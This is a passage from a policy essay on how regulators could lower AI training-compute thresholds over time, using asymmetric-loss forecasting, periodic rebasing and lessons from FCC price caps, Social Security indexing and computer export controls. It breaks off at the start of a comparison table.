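p = o ÷ (o + u)

The accepted chance that the threshold is too high therefore equals the harm from cutting too far divided by the sum of the harms from cutting too far and cutting too little. If cutting too little is nine times worse, that chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

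The economist Clive Granger derived the general form of this rule in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969). When errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, the best forecast is biased toward the less harmful error. A shop that loses more from running out of bread than from throwing some away should bake more than it expects to sell.

For compute thresholds, the one in force is too high whenever G exceeds g, so the regulator should choose a g that G has probability p of exceeding. The example below uses a median of 2.83 a year, which corresponds to the rounded halving time of eight months in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, and the earlier s_r of 0.118 orders of magnitude. (The 3.1 used before was the middle of the paper's interval.) On a bell curve, a value with a 10% chance of being exceeded is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so

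log g = log 2.83 + 1.28 × 0.118 = 0.60

and g is 4.0. The table gives the results for other cost ratios, again starting from 10^25 FLOP.

| Relative cost | Accepted chance of being too high | Annual factor | Threshold after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot four times worse | 80% | 2.25 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.8 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Undershoot four times worse | 20% | 3.6 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
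| Undershoot nine times worse | 10% | 4.0 | 9.7 × 10^21 |
| Undershoot 99 times worse | 1% | 5.3 | 2.3 × 10^21 |

The rule can also show how harmful undershoot would have to be, relative to overshoot, to justify an existing schedule. On these figures, cutting by a factor of three each year implies that undershoot is about 1.4 times as harmful as overshoot, while never cutting implies that overshoot is roughly 15,000 times as harmful as undershoot. A bell curve isn't reliable that far from its center, but the result shows that the usual complaints about overshoot can't justify a permanently fixed threshold if the aim is to hold capability constant. Opponents of cuts need a different aim, such as following the frontier, or a different way of dealing with models that need less compute.

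### How the safety margin grows

The annual factors in the table are fairly close, but their differences compound. If cutting too little is nine times worse than cutting too far, the threshold is a factor of 1.4 below the median path after one year and a factor of 5.7 below it after five. Christoffersen and Diebold explain in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997) that the best bias depends on how uncertain the forecast is, so a forecaster should allow a wider margin as uncertainty increases.

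If all the uncertainty is about the average efficiency gain, a constant g gives the right margin every year, but with yearly shocks it does not. The next table adds the illustrative yearly shock of 0.2 orders of magnitude from the earlier section, with undershoot still counted as nine times worse than overshoot.

| Year | Times below the median path, without shocks | With shocks | Factor for that year's cut, with shocks |
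|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 4.1 |

One unusually good year could make the threshold too high almost at once, so a cautious regulator would make a larger first cut and then keep cutting at a nearly constant rate. A law that fixed g at 4.0 from the start would give too little protection in every year of the table.

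After five years, and leaving out the shocks, a schedule that cuts at the median rate produces an average overshoot of 0.24 orders of magnitude and an average undershoot of the same size, counting each error as zero when the threshold is off in the other direction. Adding the margin, by cutting by a factor of 4.0 instead, reduces the average undershoot to 0.03 but raises the average overshoot to 0.78. If undershoot is nine times worse than overshoot, the margin lowers the total expected loss by 56%. If the two errors are equally bad, it raises the loss by 72%.

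### Where the rule breaks down

Few people would accept everything that follows from treating harm as proportional to the error in orders of magnitude. If cutting too little is nine times worse per order of magnitude than cutting too far, a threshold ten times too high is as bad as one a billion times too low. The lower threshold would cover almost anything anyone trained, and even a very cautious regulator would probably prefer the one that was ten times too high.

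The model counts also suggest that the harm from cutting too far rises faster than the rule assumes. If each tenfold cut triples the number of models covered, a threshold ten times too low brings in about twice as many unnecessary models as the correct threshold covers, and one 100 times too low brings in about eight times as many. Doubling the error from one order of magnitude to two therefore quadruples the harm, as it would if the harm grew with the square of the error.

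If the harms of undershoot and overshoot both grow this way, and undershoot is still nine times worse for an error of the same size, a tenfold undershoot is as bad as a thousandfold overshoot, which is easier to believe. The best annual factor falls from 4.0 to 3.6 because the regulator has more reason to avoid very large overshoots.

The harm from cutting too little might instead grow much faster than the harm from cutting too far. Suppose a threshold 100 times too high were about ten times as harmful as one ten times too high, while the harm from a threshold set too low still grew only with the logarithm of the error. One such harm formula leads to the threshold obtained by averaging the possible efficiency multiples, which requires a larger cut every year. Without yearly shocks, that threshold is about one-fortieth of the median path's after ten years.

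MIRI's cliff is harder to fit into the rule, because the harm might be slight up to some point and catastrophic just beyond it. Suppose that point is where the threshold is ten times too high. A regulator who cut at the median rate of 2.83 would have a 0.2% chance of passing it by year three, 4.5% by year five and 20% by year ten. Keeping the chance below 1% would require no safety margin for the first three and a half years, but by year five the threshold would have to be the median path's value divided by 2.4.

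If the original threshold were at the edge of the cliff, the same 1% limit would require cutting it by a factor of 5.3 from the first year. The right schedule therefore depends on where the cliff is, which Barnett and MIRI both say nobody knows.

The cost ratio depends on values as well as facts. A start-up founder, an inspector and someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would choose very different ratios, and no measurement could settle their disagreement. Legislators could at least state the ratio they are using, so that others can see whether a disputed schedule reflects a forecast about technology or a view about acceptable risk.

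On current evidence, the forecast can matter more than the ratio of harm between overshoot and undershoot. An official who used Ho's 2026 estimate and considered overshoot four times worse would cut the threshold by a factor of about 3.5 a year. An official who used the 2024 estimate and considered undershoot four times worse would cut it by a factor of 3.6, nearly the same amount despite the opposite priority.

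With the 2026 estimate and undershoot weighted nine to one over overshoot, the rule gives the top of Ho's interval, a factor of 50 a year, which is much less practical. After five years of such cuts, a single A100 could reach the threshold in under two minutes, and no regulator could monitor every computer capable of that. With uncertainty this wide, a cautious regulator would do better to commit to fewer years at a time than to keep choosing a larger g.

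## Rebasing the threshold

A regulator that commits to fewer years of cuts at a time must regularly measure how much training methods have improved. It can then rebase the threshold, resetting it to a newly measured level instead of only changing the factor for future cuts. But the measurements are noisy, and a regulator that relies on them too heavily can do worse than one that keeps to the original schedule.

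### The procedure

1. On the first day, choose a reference capability for the threshold to stand for, and record how to test for it.
2. At each review, measure the least compute with which anyone can now reach that capability. This is the correct threshold.
3. Divide the threshold in force by the correct one to get the level error.
4. Reset the threshold to the correct level.
5. Estimate a new annual factor from how far the compute needed has fallen between measurements.

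A fixed score on a general index is the easiest reference to define. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The index uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Its scale has no natural zero or unit, so they took both from a single benchmark, a commonsense reasoning test called WinoGrande. If a later version used a different benchmark to set the scale, every score would shift, and a regulator might mistake the shift for an efficiency gain. Keeping the original tests and rerunning a few old models on them at each review would reveal the shift.

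General scores also hide differences between skills. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that uses images. If legislators are worried about AI finding software flaws, the reference should be a test of that skill.

The second step is the hardest. As a check on their main method, Ho, Denain and colleagues grouped models into ten overlapping ranges of capability, each 0.3 units wide on their scale. In each range they took the first model to reach it and the later models that set new records for low compute, then fitted a line. The estimated annual reductions in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and they call the method quite unreliable.

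Part of the trouble is the width of the ranges. On their central estimate of how much compute adds to capability, 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute, so two models in the same range could differ that much without any improvement in methods. A regulator can reduce this problem by multiplying each model's compute by

e^((reference score − model's score) / 0.168)

where 0.168 is their estimate of the effect of compute. A model that scores 0.1 units above the reference would then count as having used 55% of its actual compute.

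Regulators could also pay for ablation studies, a possibility Erben and colleagues raise. In these experiments, researchers remove one innovation at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Such studies are prohibitively expensive for the largest models, so the results would probably come from smaller ones, where each innovation may save a different amount of compute.

### Correcting the level as well as the factor

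If the regulator divides the threshold by three each year when the true factor is two, it will be 3.4 times too low by year three.

If a review finds the mistake and the regulator only changes g from three to two, the error stops growing but doesn't go away. The threshold in force and the correct threshold then both halve every year, so the one in force stays 3.4 times too low. Rebasing removes the accumulated error by raising the threshold from 3.7 × 10^23 to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

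| Response in year three | Times too low in year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| Correct only the factor | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Correct only the level | correct | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Correct both | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Correcting only the level buys three years, after which the threshold is as wrong as it was before the review.

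Officials who don't want to announce an increase could reach the correct level by cutting more slowly. Dividing by 1.09 in each of the next two years would make the threshold correct in year five, when annual halving could resume. Until then, developers of harmless models would have to keep complying.

### How long a schedule can run between reviews

Suppose the regulator can tolerate a threshold that is up to B times too high or too low. If the last review set the threshold correctly, the level error t years later is (G/g)^t. Setting this equal to B or 1/B and taking logarithms gives the longest safe interval:

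t = ln B ÷ |ln(G/g)|

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so the formula covers overshoot and undershoot alike.

| Assumed and true factors (either way round) | Up to 1.5 times off | Up to 2 times off | Up to 3 times off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 and 3 | 3.8 years | 6.6 years | 10.4 years |
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 year | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 and 10 | 4 months | 7 months | 11 months |
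| 2 and 10 | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |

The formula assumes that the regulator spreads the cuts evenly over the year. With a single annual cut and a G of ten, after 3.6 months the threshold would be twice as high as it should be, because no cut would yet have offset the gain.

Since nobody knows G in advance, a regulator can apply the formula to each end of an interval around it. With a g of 3.1 and the 2024 interval of 1.8 to 5.3, the threshold could be off by a factor of two after 1.3 years. If the regulator wants to be 95% sure, adding the illustrative yearly shocks of 0.2 orders of magnitude shortens this to about six months. Ho's 2026 interval of 2 to 50, with a g of ten, gives five months even without shocks. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year and Casper and colleagues suggest two to four, which is about as often as these figures require.

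Frequent rebasing also reduces the safety margin that a cautious regulator needs. The next table shows the margin just before each review if undershoot is nine times worse than overshoot. It uses the 2024 interval with yearly shocks, and the last column assumes that the regulator resets the threshold to match the latest measurement.

| Years between reviews | Times below the median path, exact measurements | Measurements with a standard deviation of 0.30 orders of magnitude |
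|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 10.6 |

Moving from five-yearly to annual reviews reduces the margin from 10.6 to 3.1. If each tenfold cut triples the number of models covered, the rule would then cover about 1.7 times as many models as the correct threshold would, down from about 3.1 times. Moving from annual to half-yearly reviews helps much less, because most of the remaining margin allows for measurement error.

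### Correcting only part of a measured gap

A regulator can do better than accept each measurement in full. Let x be the true gap between the threshold in force and the correct one, in orders of magnitude. Before measuring, the regulator expects x to be zero on average, with variance V_p (the prior variance). The measurement equals x plus a random error with variance V_m.

If the regulator corrects a share w of the measured gap, the expected square of the gap that remains is

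(1 − w)^2 × V_p + w^2 × V_m

The first term comes from correcting too little of a real gap, and the second from correcting for an error in the measurement. The sum is smallest when (1 − w) × V_p = w × V_m, which gives

w = V_p ÷ (V_p + V_m)

The share to correct is therefore the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the measurement variance.

With the same interval and shocks as before, the prior standard deviation two years after an exact reset is 0.37 orders of magnitude. Suppose the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.30, which puts it within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The variances are then 0.137 and 0.090, so w is 0.60. If the threshold appears to be half an order of magnitude too low (a factor of 3.2), the regulator should raise it by 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of two).

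The right share rises the longer the schedule has been running, from 37% after one year to 73% after three and 86% after five, because older forecasts are less reliable. In the year-three example, a regulator with this measurement would raise the threshold to about 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP rather than the full 1.25 × 10^24.

The same rule applies to the annual factor. Two measurements three years apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.30, estimate the average yearly gain with an uncertainty of 0.14 orders of magnitude. Yearly shocks raise this to 0.18. The regulator's earlier estimate had an uncertainty of only 0.118, so the new evidence should get a weight of about 29%. A regulator that assumed a factor of three and measured two should change g to about 2.7. The measurements are much more useful for setting the current threshold than for deciding how fast to cut it next.

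*Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) found a similar danger in relying too heavily on recent data. It tested whether resetting an enforcement threshold for crypto-assets, using only the last two to seven periods of data, would reduce losses. When missed cases counted as ten times as harmful as false alarms, none of the resets closed the gap between the threshold's performance and the best possible. Using only two periods more than doubled the gap on average. Compute thresholds are a different problem, but they also involve scarce data and errors that do unequal harm.

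After the 60% correction, the true gap is still uncertain by 0.23 orders of magnitude, so the threshold could be off by a factor of 2.9 in either direction. A regulator with measurements this noisy cannot promise to keep the error within a factor of two, however often it reviews the threshold.

The correction also depends on whether undershoot and overshoot are equally bad. If undershoot is nine times worse, the remaining uncertainty calls for a safety margin of about a factor of two. For a threshold that has followed the median path and now looks 3.2 times too low, this margin cancels the twofold increase, so the regulator should leave the threshold alone. If the threshold looks 3.2 times too high, the margin turns the twofold cut into a fourfold one.

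A standard deviation of 0.30 may be too low. The annual reductions that Ho, Denain and colleagues found in their ten capability ranges have a standard deviation of 0.83 orders of magnitude, although some of that spread may reflect real differences between capability levels. A measurement that noisy would justify correcting only 17% of the gap after two years, so an apparent 3.2-fold error would justify changing the threshold by about 20%.

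### Why rebasing can't fix a biased measurement

Random errors tend to cancel out over several reviews, but a bias pushes the threshold in the same direction every time. Suppose the most efficient developers keep their compute figures secret, so the compute needed always looks three times as high as it is. If a regulator started with a correct threshold and closed 60% of the apparent gap at each review, the threshold would be 1.9 times the correct value after the first review, 2.5 times after the second and 2.8 times after the third. The regulator would seem to be succeeding, because the measured gap would shrink toward zero.

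A constant bias cancels out of the annual factor because that factor depends only on the ratio between two measurements. The threshold could therefore be wrong even if the regulator's g is exactly right.

Using the lowest compute estimate creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose ten developers all need the same compute, but the estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.30 orders of magnitude. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be too low by a factor of 2.9. A regulator who cut the threshold to match it would be responding to estimation error. Using the median would avoid this, but when developers really do differ in efficiency, the median would not reflect the most efficient ones.

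Training models to pass a particular test can also make the compute needed for a capability look too low. If developers know which test the regulator uses, their models may reach the required score without gaining the capability it is supposed to represent. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use a broad set of evaluations and leave a substantial safety margin for their imprecision. Because this bias leads to cutting the threshold too far, the margin helps only if it makes the cut smaller. A margin meant to guard against cutting too little would make the error worse.

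Changes in how developers count compute are another risk. Casper and colleagues point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train it. If one review counted the compute for such a model and the next left it out, the compute needed would appear to fall even if methods had not improved.

An inefficient baseline model can also exaggerate the efficiency gain. A commenter on MIRI's analysis argued that its high estimate came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model of similar capability would look like a breakthrough by comparison. Some capability levels without those models still show annual reductions of 16- to 26-fold, so the two models probably don't explain the whole result. But a regulator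 who used an inefficient model to set the original threshold would later mistake the correction of that error for progress.

More data of the same kind won't remove any of these biases, but comparing measures with different weaknesses can expose them. If estimates from public benchmarks and the regulator's own experiments keep differing by about the same factor, one of them is probably biased, and the regulator should find out which before moving the threshold.

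### Deciding when to rebase

Erben and colleagues compare three ways to keep a threshold up to date. One is to link it to the largest training runs, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known run. This is simple, but the threshold then follows the frontier instead of a fixed level of capability.

Another option is to hold reviews on set dates. This gives officials time to consult experts and lets developers plan ahead, but developers can also time their training runs and announcements around the reviews. A treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil would have its parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

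Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer the third, continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Its staff would build expertise and could respond quickly to new evidence, but developers would be less certain about when the rules might change. The two approaches are compatible if the body holds its twice-yearly reviews and can also call an early one. Staffing may be the main obstacle, since much of the evidence would probably have to come from the 36-person EU unit that Stan described.

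The EU's experience so far suggests that threshold reviews need fixed dates. The European Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on updating its threshold, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In February 2026 a threshold review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. A fixed review date would at least require the Commission to decide publicly whether to change it.

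Some discoveries would require changing the threshold before the next review. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They warn that a similar jump could come with little notice. If one came just after a half-yearly review, the threshold would be about seven times too high for six months, long enough to finish most training runs, which take two to six months. The thirty-day emergency power in their draft treaty would cover this case.

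Another possible international regime would let a neutral board of experts vote quickly to lower the thresholds after a discovery, and would otherwise raise them slightly every day. The daily increase is meant to prevent a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause on AI development ends. It would work against a threshold meant to hold capability fixed, but legislators could adopt the expert vote without the daily increase.

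Discoveries can only prompt cuts, because nobody announces that training methods have improved less than expected. A regulator who divides by three when the true factor is two would never receive a signal to stop, so regulators still need scheduled reviews to find thresholds that are too low.

Statistical warnings can help decide when to hold an early review. In simulations by Ho, Denain and colleagues, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. If the pace changed in one period out of five, and the method caught every change, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. After an alarm, it therefore makes sense to measure again before deciding whether to move the threshold.

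A stricter trigger would give fewer false alarms but react later. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives a common standard from AI companies' safety policies: progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. If efficiency had been improving threefold a year and that rate of progress became five times faster, a threshold still falling at the old rate would be three times too high when the alarm sounded three months later.

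Research on forecasting models supports a two-stage approach. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) recommends routine checks with an easily computed measure, followed by a full comparison of alternatives only when that measure looks bad. The forecaster then replaces the model only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of the change.

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) found that, in simulations of changing conditions, a rule triggered by evidence beat a well-tuned fixed schedule in all 72 cases and lowered costs by about a third on average. The rule did only slightly better than a standard method for detecting change, so reacting to evidence seems to matter more than which evidence-based rule the forecaster uses. A regulator would have far less data than these simulated forecasters and would probably gain less.

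### Notice, step limits and existing models

Developers need time to respond to a lower threshold because they commit compute before training begins. This point also appears in the AI Act's recitals, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a nonbinding range for future thresholds so that developers can plan their next runs. Regulators don't need to give notice before raising the threshold, because an increase only removes obligations.

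A notice period means the measurement behind a new threshold is older by the time the threshold takes effect. Over six months' notice, the correct threshold falls by a factor of 1.7 if G is three and 3.2 if G is ten. The regulator should therefore announce the threshold it expects to be correct on the effective date.

A cap on the size of each change protects developers from a single bad measurement, but it has to leave room for ordinary progress. Suppose G is three, reviews take place every six months and no cut may exceed a factor of three. Keeping up with normal progress uses a factor of 1.7 at each review, which leaves another 1.7 for correcting past errors. After a jump as large as the Transformer's, the threshold would take four reviews, or two years, to catch up. With a cap of 1.7, it would never catch up. Emergency changes should therefore be exempt from the cap, perhaps with a higher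 standard of evidence.

Rebasing can also show that the regulator treated existing models wrongly. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP in year two of the three-versus-two example. The threshold in force was 1.1 × 10^24, so the rule covered the model, but the correct threshold was 2.5 × 10^24. In year three the regulator raises the threshold to 1.25 × 10^24, which the model still exceeds. To release the developer from the rule, the regulator would have to compare the model with the correct threshold for year two.

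If the threshold was too high, the regulator has missed models it should have covered. A reporting rule can still require their developers to notify the regulator and test the models late, but a ban can't undo training that was legal at the time.

Developers will also try to influence the measurements. A company with unusually efficient methods has reason to hide them, because the threshold will then stay above its training runs. A company whose models are far above the threshold may have reason to reveal an efficient method, because a cut would burden its smaller rivals. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could disclose results strategically without releasing the capabilities in question.

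Regulators can make this harder by reproducing an important result before acting on it and by requiring the itemized, auditable compute reports that Casper and colleagues recommend. But developers below the threshold don't have to file these reports, so the regulator may know least about the efficient models that should prompt a cut.

### A floor for the threshold

Even a perfectly measured threshold will eventually fall to a level that ordinary computing can reach. If a regulator set a floor at 10^22 FLOP, the bottom of MIRI's monitored range, the threshold would reach it after log(T(0)/10^22) ÷ log G years.

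| Starting threshold | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (California) | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 10^25 (EU) | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10^24 (MIRI's proposed ban) | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |

Enforcement may become impractical sooner. MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues note that this limit would have to fall as the compute needed falls. If it fell threefold a year, the limit would be about five H100s after one year and less than one after three. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

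Developers might also split a training run across several clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which might make this harder. If that weren't enough, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but that would make it harder and more intrusive to track chips.

When the threshold reaches the floor, the regulator should stop cutting it but keep measuring. If the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and G is three, the correct threshold in year eight would be 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and the floor would be nearly seven times higher. Publishing the correct threshold would show legislators how much the rule was missing, and that they needed one based on something other than training compute.

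## How other indexed rules built up and corrected errors

No regulator has yet cut a compute threshold every year, so evidence on whether regulators notice and correct accumulated errors has to come from other fields. Three American rules are well documented: limits on telephone charges, the Social Security benefit formula and controls on computer exports. In each case, officials relied on a forecast about technology or the economy that turned out to be wrong.

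### Telephone price caps

Long-distance telephone companies used to pay local companies for carrying each end of a call. From 1991, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) capped what the largest local companies could charge for this. The cap rose each year by the inflation rate minus a percentage called the productivity offset, or X-factor. The FCC subtracted the offset because telephone companies' productivity was growing faster than the rest of the economy's. With inflation at 5% and an offset of 3.3%, the cap rose by 1.7%. The offset corresponds to g in a compute schedule.

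The FCC based its first offset on the average of two studies, according to the federal appeals court ruling *Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1996). One study found productivity growth of 3.5% a year since 1984, and the other found 2.1% a year between 1928 and 1989. The FCC added half a percentage point to the 2.8% average because it expected the caps themselves to encourage efficiency.

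The FCC knew that this figure might be wrong, so it added a safeguard. A company that chose the 3.3% offset and earned a return above 12.25% had to lower its next cap to give back half of its earnings between 12.25% and 16.25%, and all of its earnings above 16.25%. The FCC expected this to happen rarely. By 1993, all seven regional Bell companies were earning enough to trigger it, which suggested that the caps were too generous.

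In 1995, after a review it had scheduled five years earlier, the FCC decided that it should have left the unusual 1984 figure out of the first study. Without that figure, the study gave 5.0% instead of 3.5%, and the FCC raised the minimum offset from 3.3% to 4.0%. It also corrected the level of the caps by requiring each company to lower its cap by 0.7% for every year it had used the smaller offset, or almost 3% after four years. Companies kept the extra money they had already collected.

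The companies sued, arguing that the FCC was changing the rules retroactively. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the reset affected only future charges. It added that the companies had known about the review since 1990, so they couldn't reasonably have assumed that the cap would stay as it was.

The FCC soon decided that 4.0% was also too low. In 1997 it adopted a new way of measuring productivity, raised the offset to 6.5% and abolished the profit-sharing safeguard, which had weakened companies' incentive to cut costs. This time it reset the cap's level to correct only one year of past error. The D.C. Circuit's *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999) illustrates how this differs from a full reset, using a cap that starts at 100 and falls by 1% a year for three years, to about 97. If the offset should have been 2%, a full reset would lower the cap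 to about 94, while a one-year reset would lower it only to 96, leaving two-thirds of the accumulated error in place.

MCI, a long-distance company that paid these charges, wanted the FCC to go back to 1991. The court allowed the one-year limit because companies would have less reason to become more efficient if they expected the FCC to keep taking back the gains. But it ruled that the FCC had not properly explained the 6.5%. The FCC had given less weight to averages that included a low estimate for 1986, without showing that the estimate was wrong. It had also relied on an upward trend between 1992 and 1995, although productivity had risen and fallen before and the figures behind the trend were "thrashing about wildly".

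The court did not say that 6.5% was too high. Companies had to file new charges within weeks, so the court suspended its ruling until April 2000, as the law firm WilmerHale explained at the time. The FCC then adopted a plan that kept 6.5%, and in 2001 another appeals court also sent that figure back for further explanation, according to the FCC (2003). Under the FCC rules, the plan's required cuts ended once a company's charges reached a target. The dispute over the 1997 order formally ended only when the last petitioners withdrew, according to the FCC's *Reconsideration of Price Cap Performance Review for Local Exchange Carriers* (2006).

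### Social Security benefits

Before 1972, Congress raised Social Security pensions by passing a new law each time. That year it made the increases automatic by tying them to consumer prices. This worked for people who had already retired, but it was flawed for people about to retire.

A new retiree's benefit depended on their average past wages and on a table that converted those wages into benefits. Wages usually rise with inflation, and the 1972 law also raised the table's amounts with inflation, so the same inflation counted twice. If wages and prices both rose by 10%, new benefits could eventually rise by up to 21%.

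The problem was small when inflation was low. The table replaced a smaller share of higher wages, which held benefits down as wages grew and helped offset the price adjustment. The estimates behind the law were based on annual growth of 5% in wages and 2.75% in prices, according to *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*, a history by former congressional staff members Kelley and Humphreys. But prices rose by 6.2% in 1973 and almost twice as fast in 1974.

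The usual measure of the error is the replacement rate, the share of a worker's final pay that the pension replaces. For an average earner retiring at 65, it rose from 34% in 1970 to 42% in 1974, according to the Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue, which Congress created in 1992. Those increases came from separate acts of Congress that used the same method, since automatic increases did not begin until June 1975. Forecasters in the 1970s expected the rate to reach 67% by 2050 under existing law. Under the economic assumptions of 1994, it would have reached 70% by about 2000. The error would then have grown by about 2% a year from the 42% starting point, three times the rate the forecasters had projected.

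Experts found the flaw quickly. In 1974 the program's trustees reported that taxes would have to rise by 27% to pay for promised benefits, and blamed the shortfall mainly on population changes. The Senate asked for a second opinion. In January 1975, five months before the first automatic benefit increase, a panel led by William Hsiao put the necessary tax increase at 55% and attributed about half of the problem to the benefit formula.

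Fixing the flaw took longer. Two administrations proposed similar solutions, and Congress also had to deal with taxes, disability insurance and an election. Three automatic increases had taken effect by the time President Carter signed the correction in December 1977. The new formula adjusted each worker's past wages for the growth of wages in the whole economy and no longer raised the conversion rates with prices. Its target replacement rate was 42%, about a tenth below what the old formula would have produced by 1979.

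Congress therefore corrected the level as well as the growth, but only for people born in 1917 or later. Older people kept the inflated formula and could increase their benefits under it by working after 1978. Two workers with similar careers, born a few weeks apart, could receive very different pensions. On a chart of benefits by birth year, the line drops sharply at 1917 and later rises again, which gave the "notch" its name.

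A transitional formula was supposed to soften the change for people born between 1917 and 1921. But it ignored earnings after age 61 and price increases between 1978 and the year a worker turned 62, so it often made little difference. GAO's *Social Security* (1988), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that Congress had not fully anticipated the rapid inflation of the six years after it passed the 1977 law.

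By 1991, "notch babies" were sending Congress large numbers of complaints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Notch Babies' Continue Fight for Increase in Their Benefits*. Members of Congress introduced more than 100 bills on the issue, including one that would have cost $42 billion in its first ten years. The Senior Citizens League's *Notch Report* argues that people close to retirement had planned around the 1972 law and that the drop in benefits was too harsh.

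The Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue concluded in 1994 that Congress owed them nothing, because the older group was receiving too much. It also thought Congress should probably have limited the older group's increases in 1977. The Ford administration's bill would have done so by excluding earnings after 1978 from the old formula. Kelley and Humphreys report that the Carter administration dropped this limit for unrelated reasons, and that hardly anyone seems to have noticed what it would have prevented.

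### Computer export controls

The United States requires licenses to export powerful computers to certain countries. In the 1990s it set the threshold by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Unlike an AI compute threshold meant to hold capability fixed, this one had to rise, because office PCs soon reached speeds that had once required a supercomputer.

The government changed the threshold seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it almost a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). On average, it grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, similar to the lower estimates of AI efficiency gains, but the increases were very uneven. The table shows the main thresholds for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, leaving out a smaller step in February 2000.

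| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Times the previous figure shown |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The threshold stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half. Military buyers faced a lower threshold of 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) shows that single processors from Motorola and AMD exceeded that lower threshold by October 1999.

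A Stanford University study that the government commissioned in 1995 predicted that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. But the study gave no empirical evidence for this prediction, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). Officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the same study described computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as already uncontrollable.

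Congress was more worried about thresholds that were too high. After the 1996 increase, exporters sold computers to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1997, Congress passed a law that made the President justify every later increase to lawmakers, and it also imposed waiting periods. Because of these requirements, the increases announced in August 2000 did not take full effect until the next fiscal year, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

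The last increase in the table may have gone too far. The government justified it by predicting that ten manufacturers would soon be selling computers that reached about 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted the ten companies in 2002, only one was making such a machine. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Senior Commerce officials said the department lacked the resources to do its own assessment, but the department maintained that its review had been thorough.

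By then the threshold had little to do with military risk. In 1999 the government said that even the slowest computers could have significant military uses, so it based the threshold on which machines it could still control. A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would help China's nuclear weapons designers, but within a year the licensing threshold was 19 times that level.

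Government and industry experts also told GAO that the unit itself, MTOPS, was an outdated and invalid measure. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) pointed out that engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS, while the licensing threshold was 28,000. Replacing the unit took more than five years. The new formula took effect in April 2006, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), but GAO (2006) still found the government's justification for the new threshold incomplete.

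### How the three cases compare

| | Telephone charges | Social Security | Computer exports |
|---|---|---|---|
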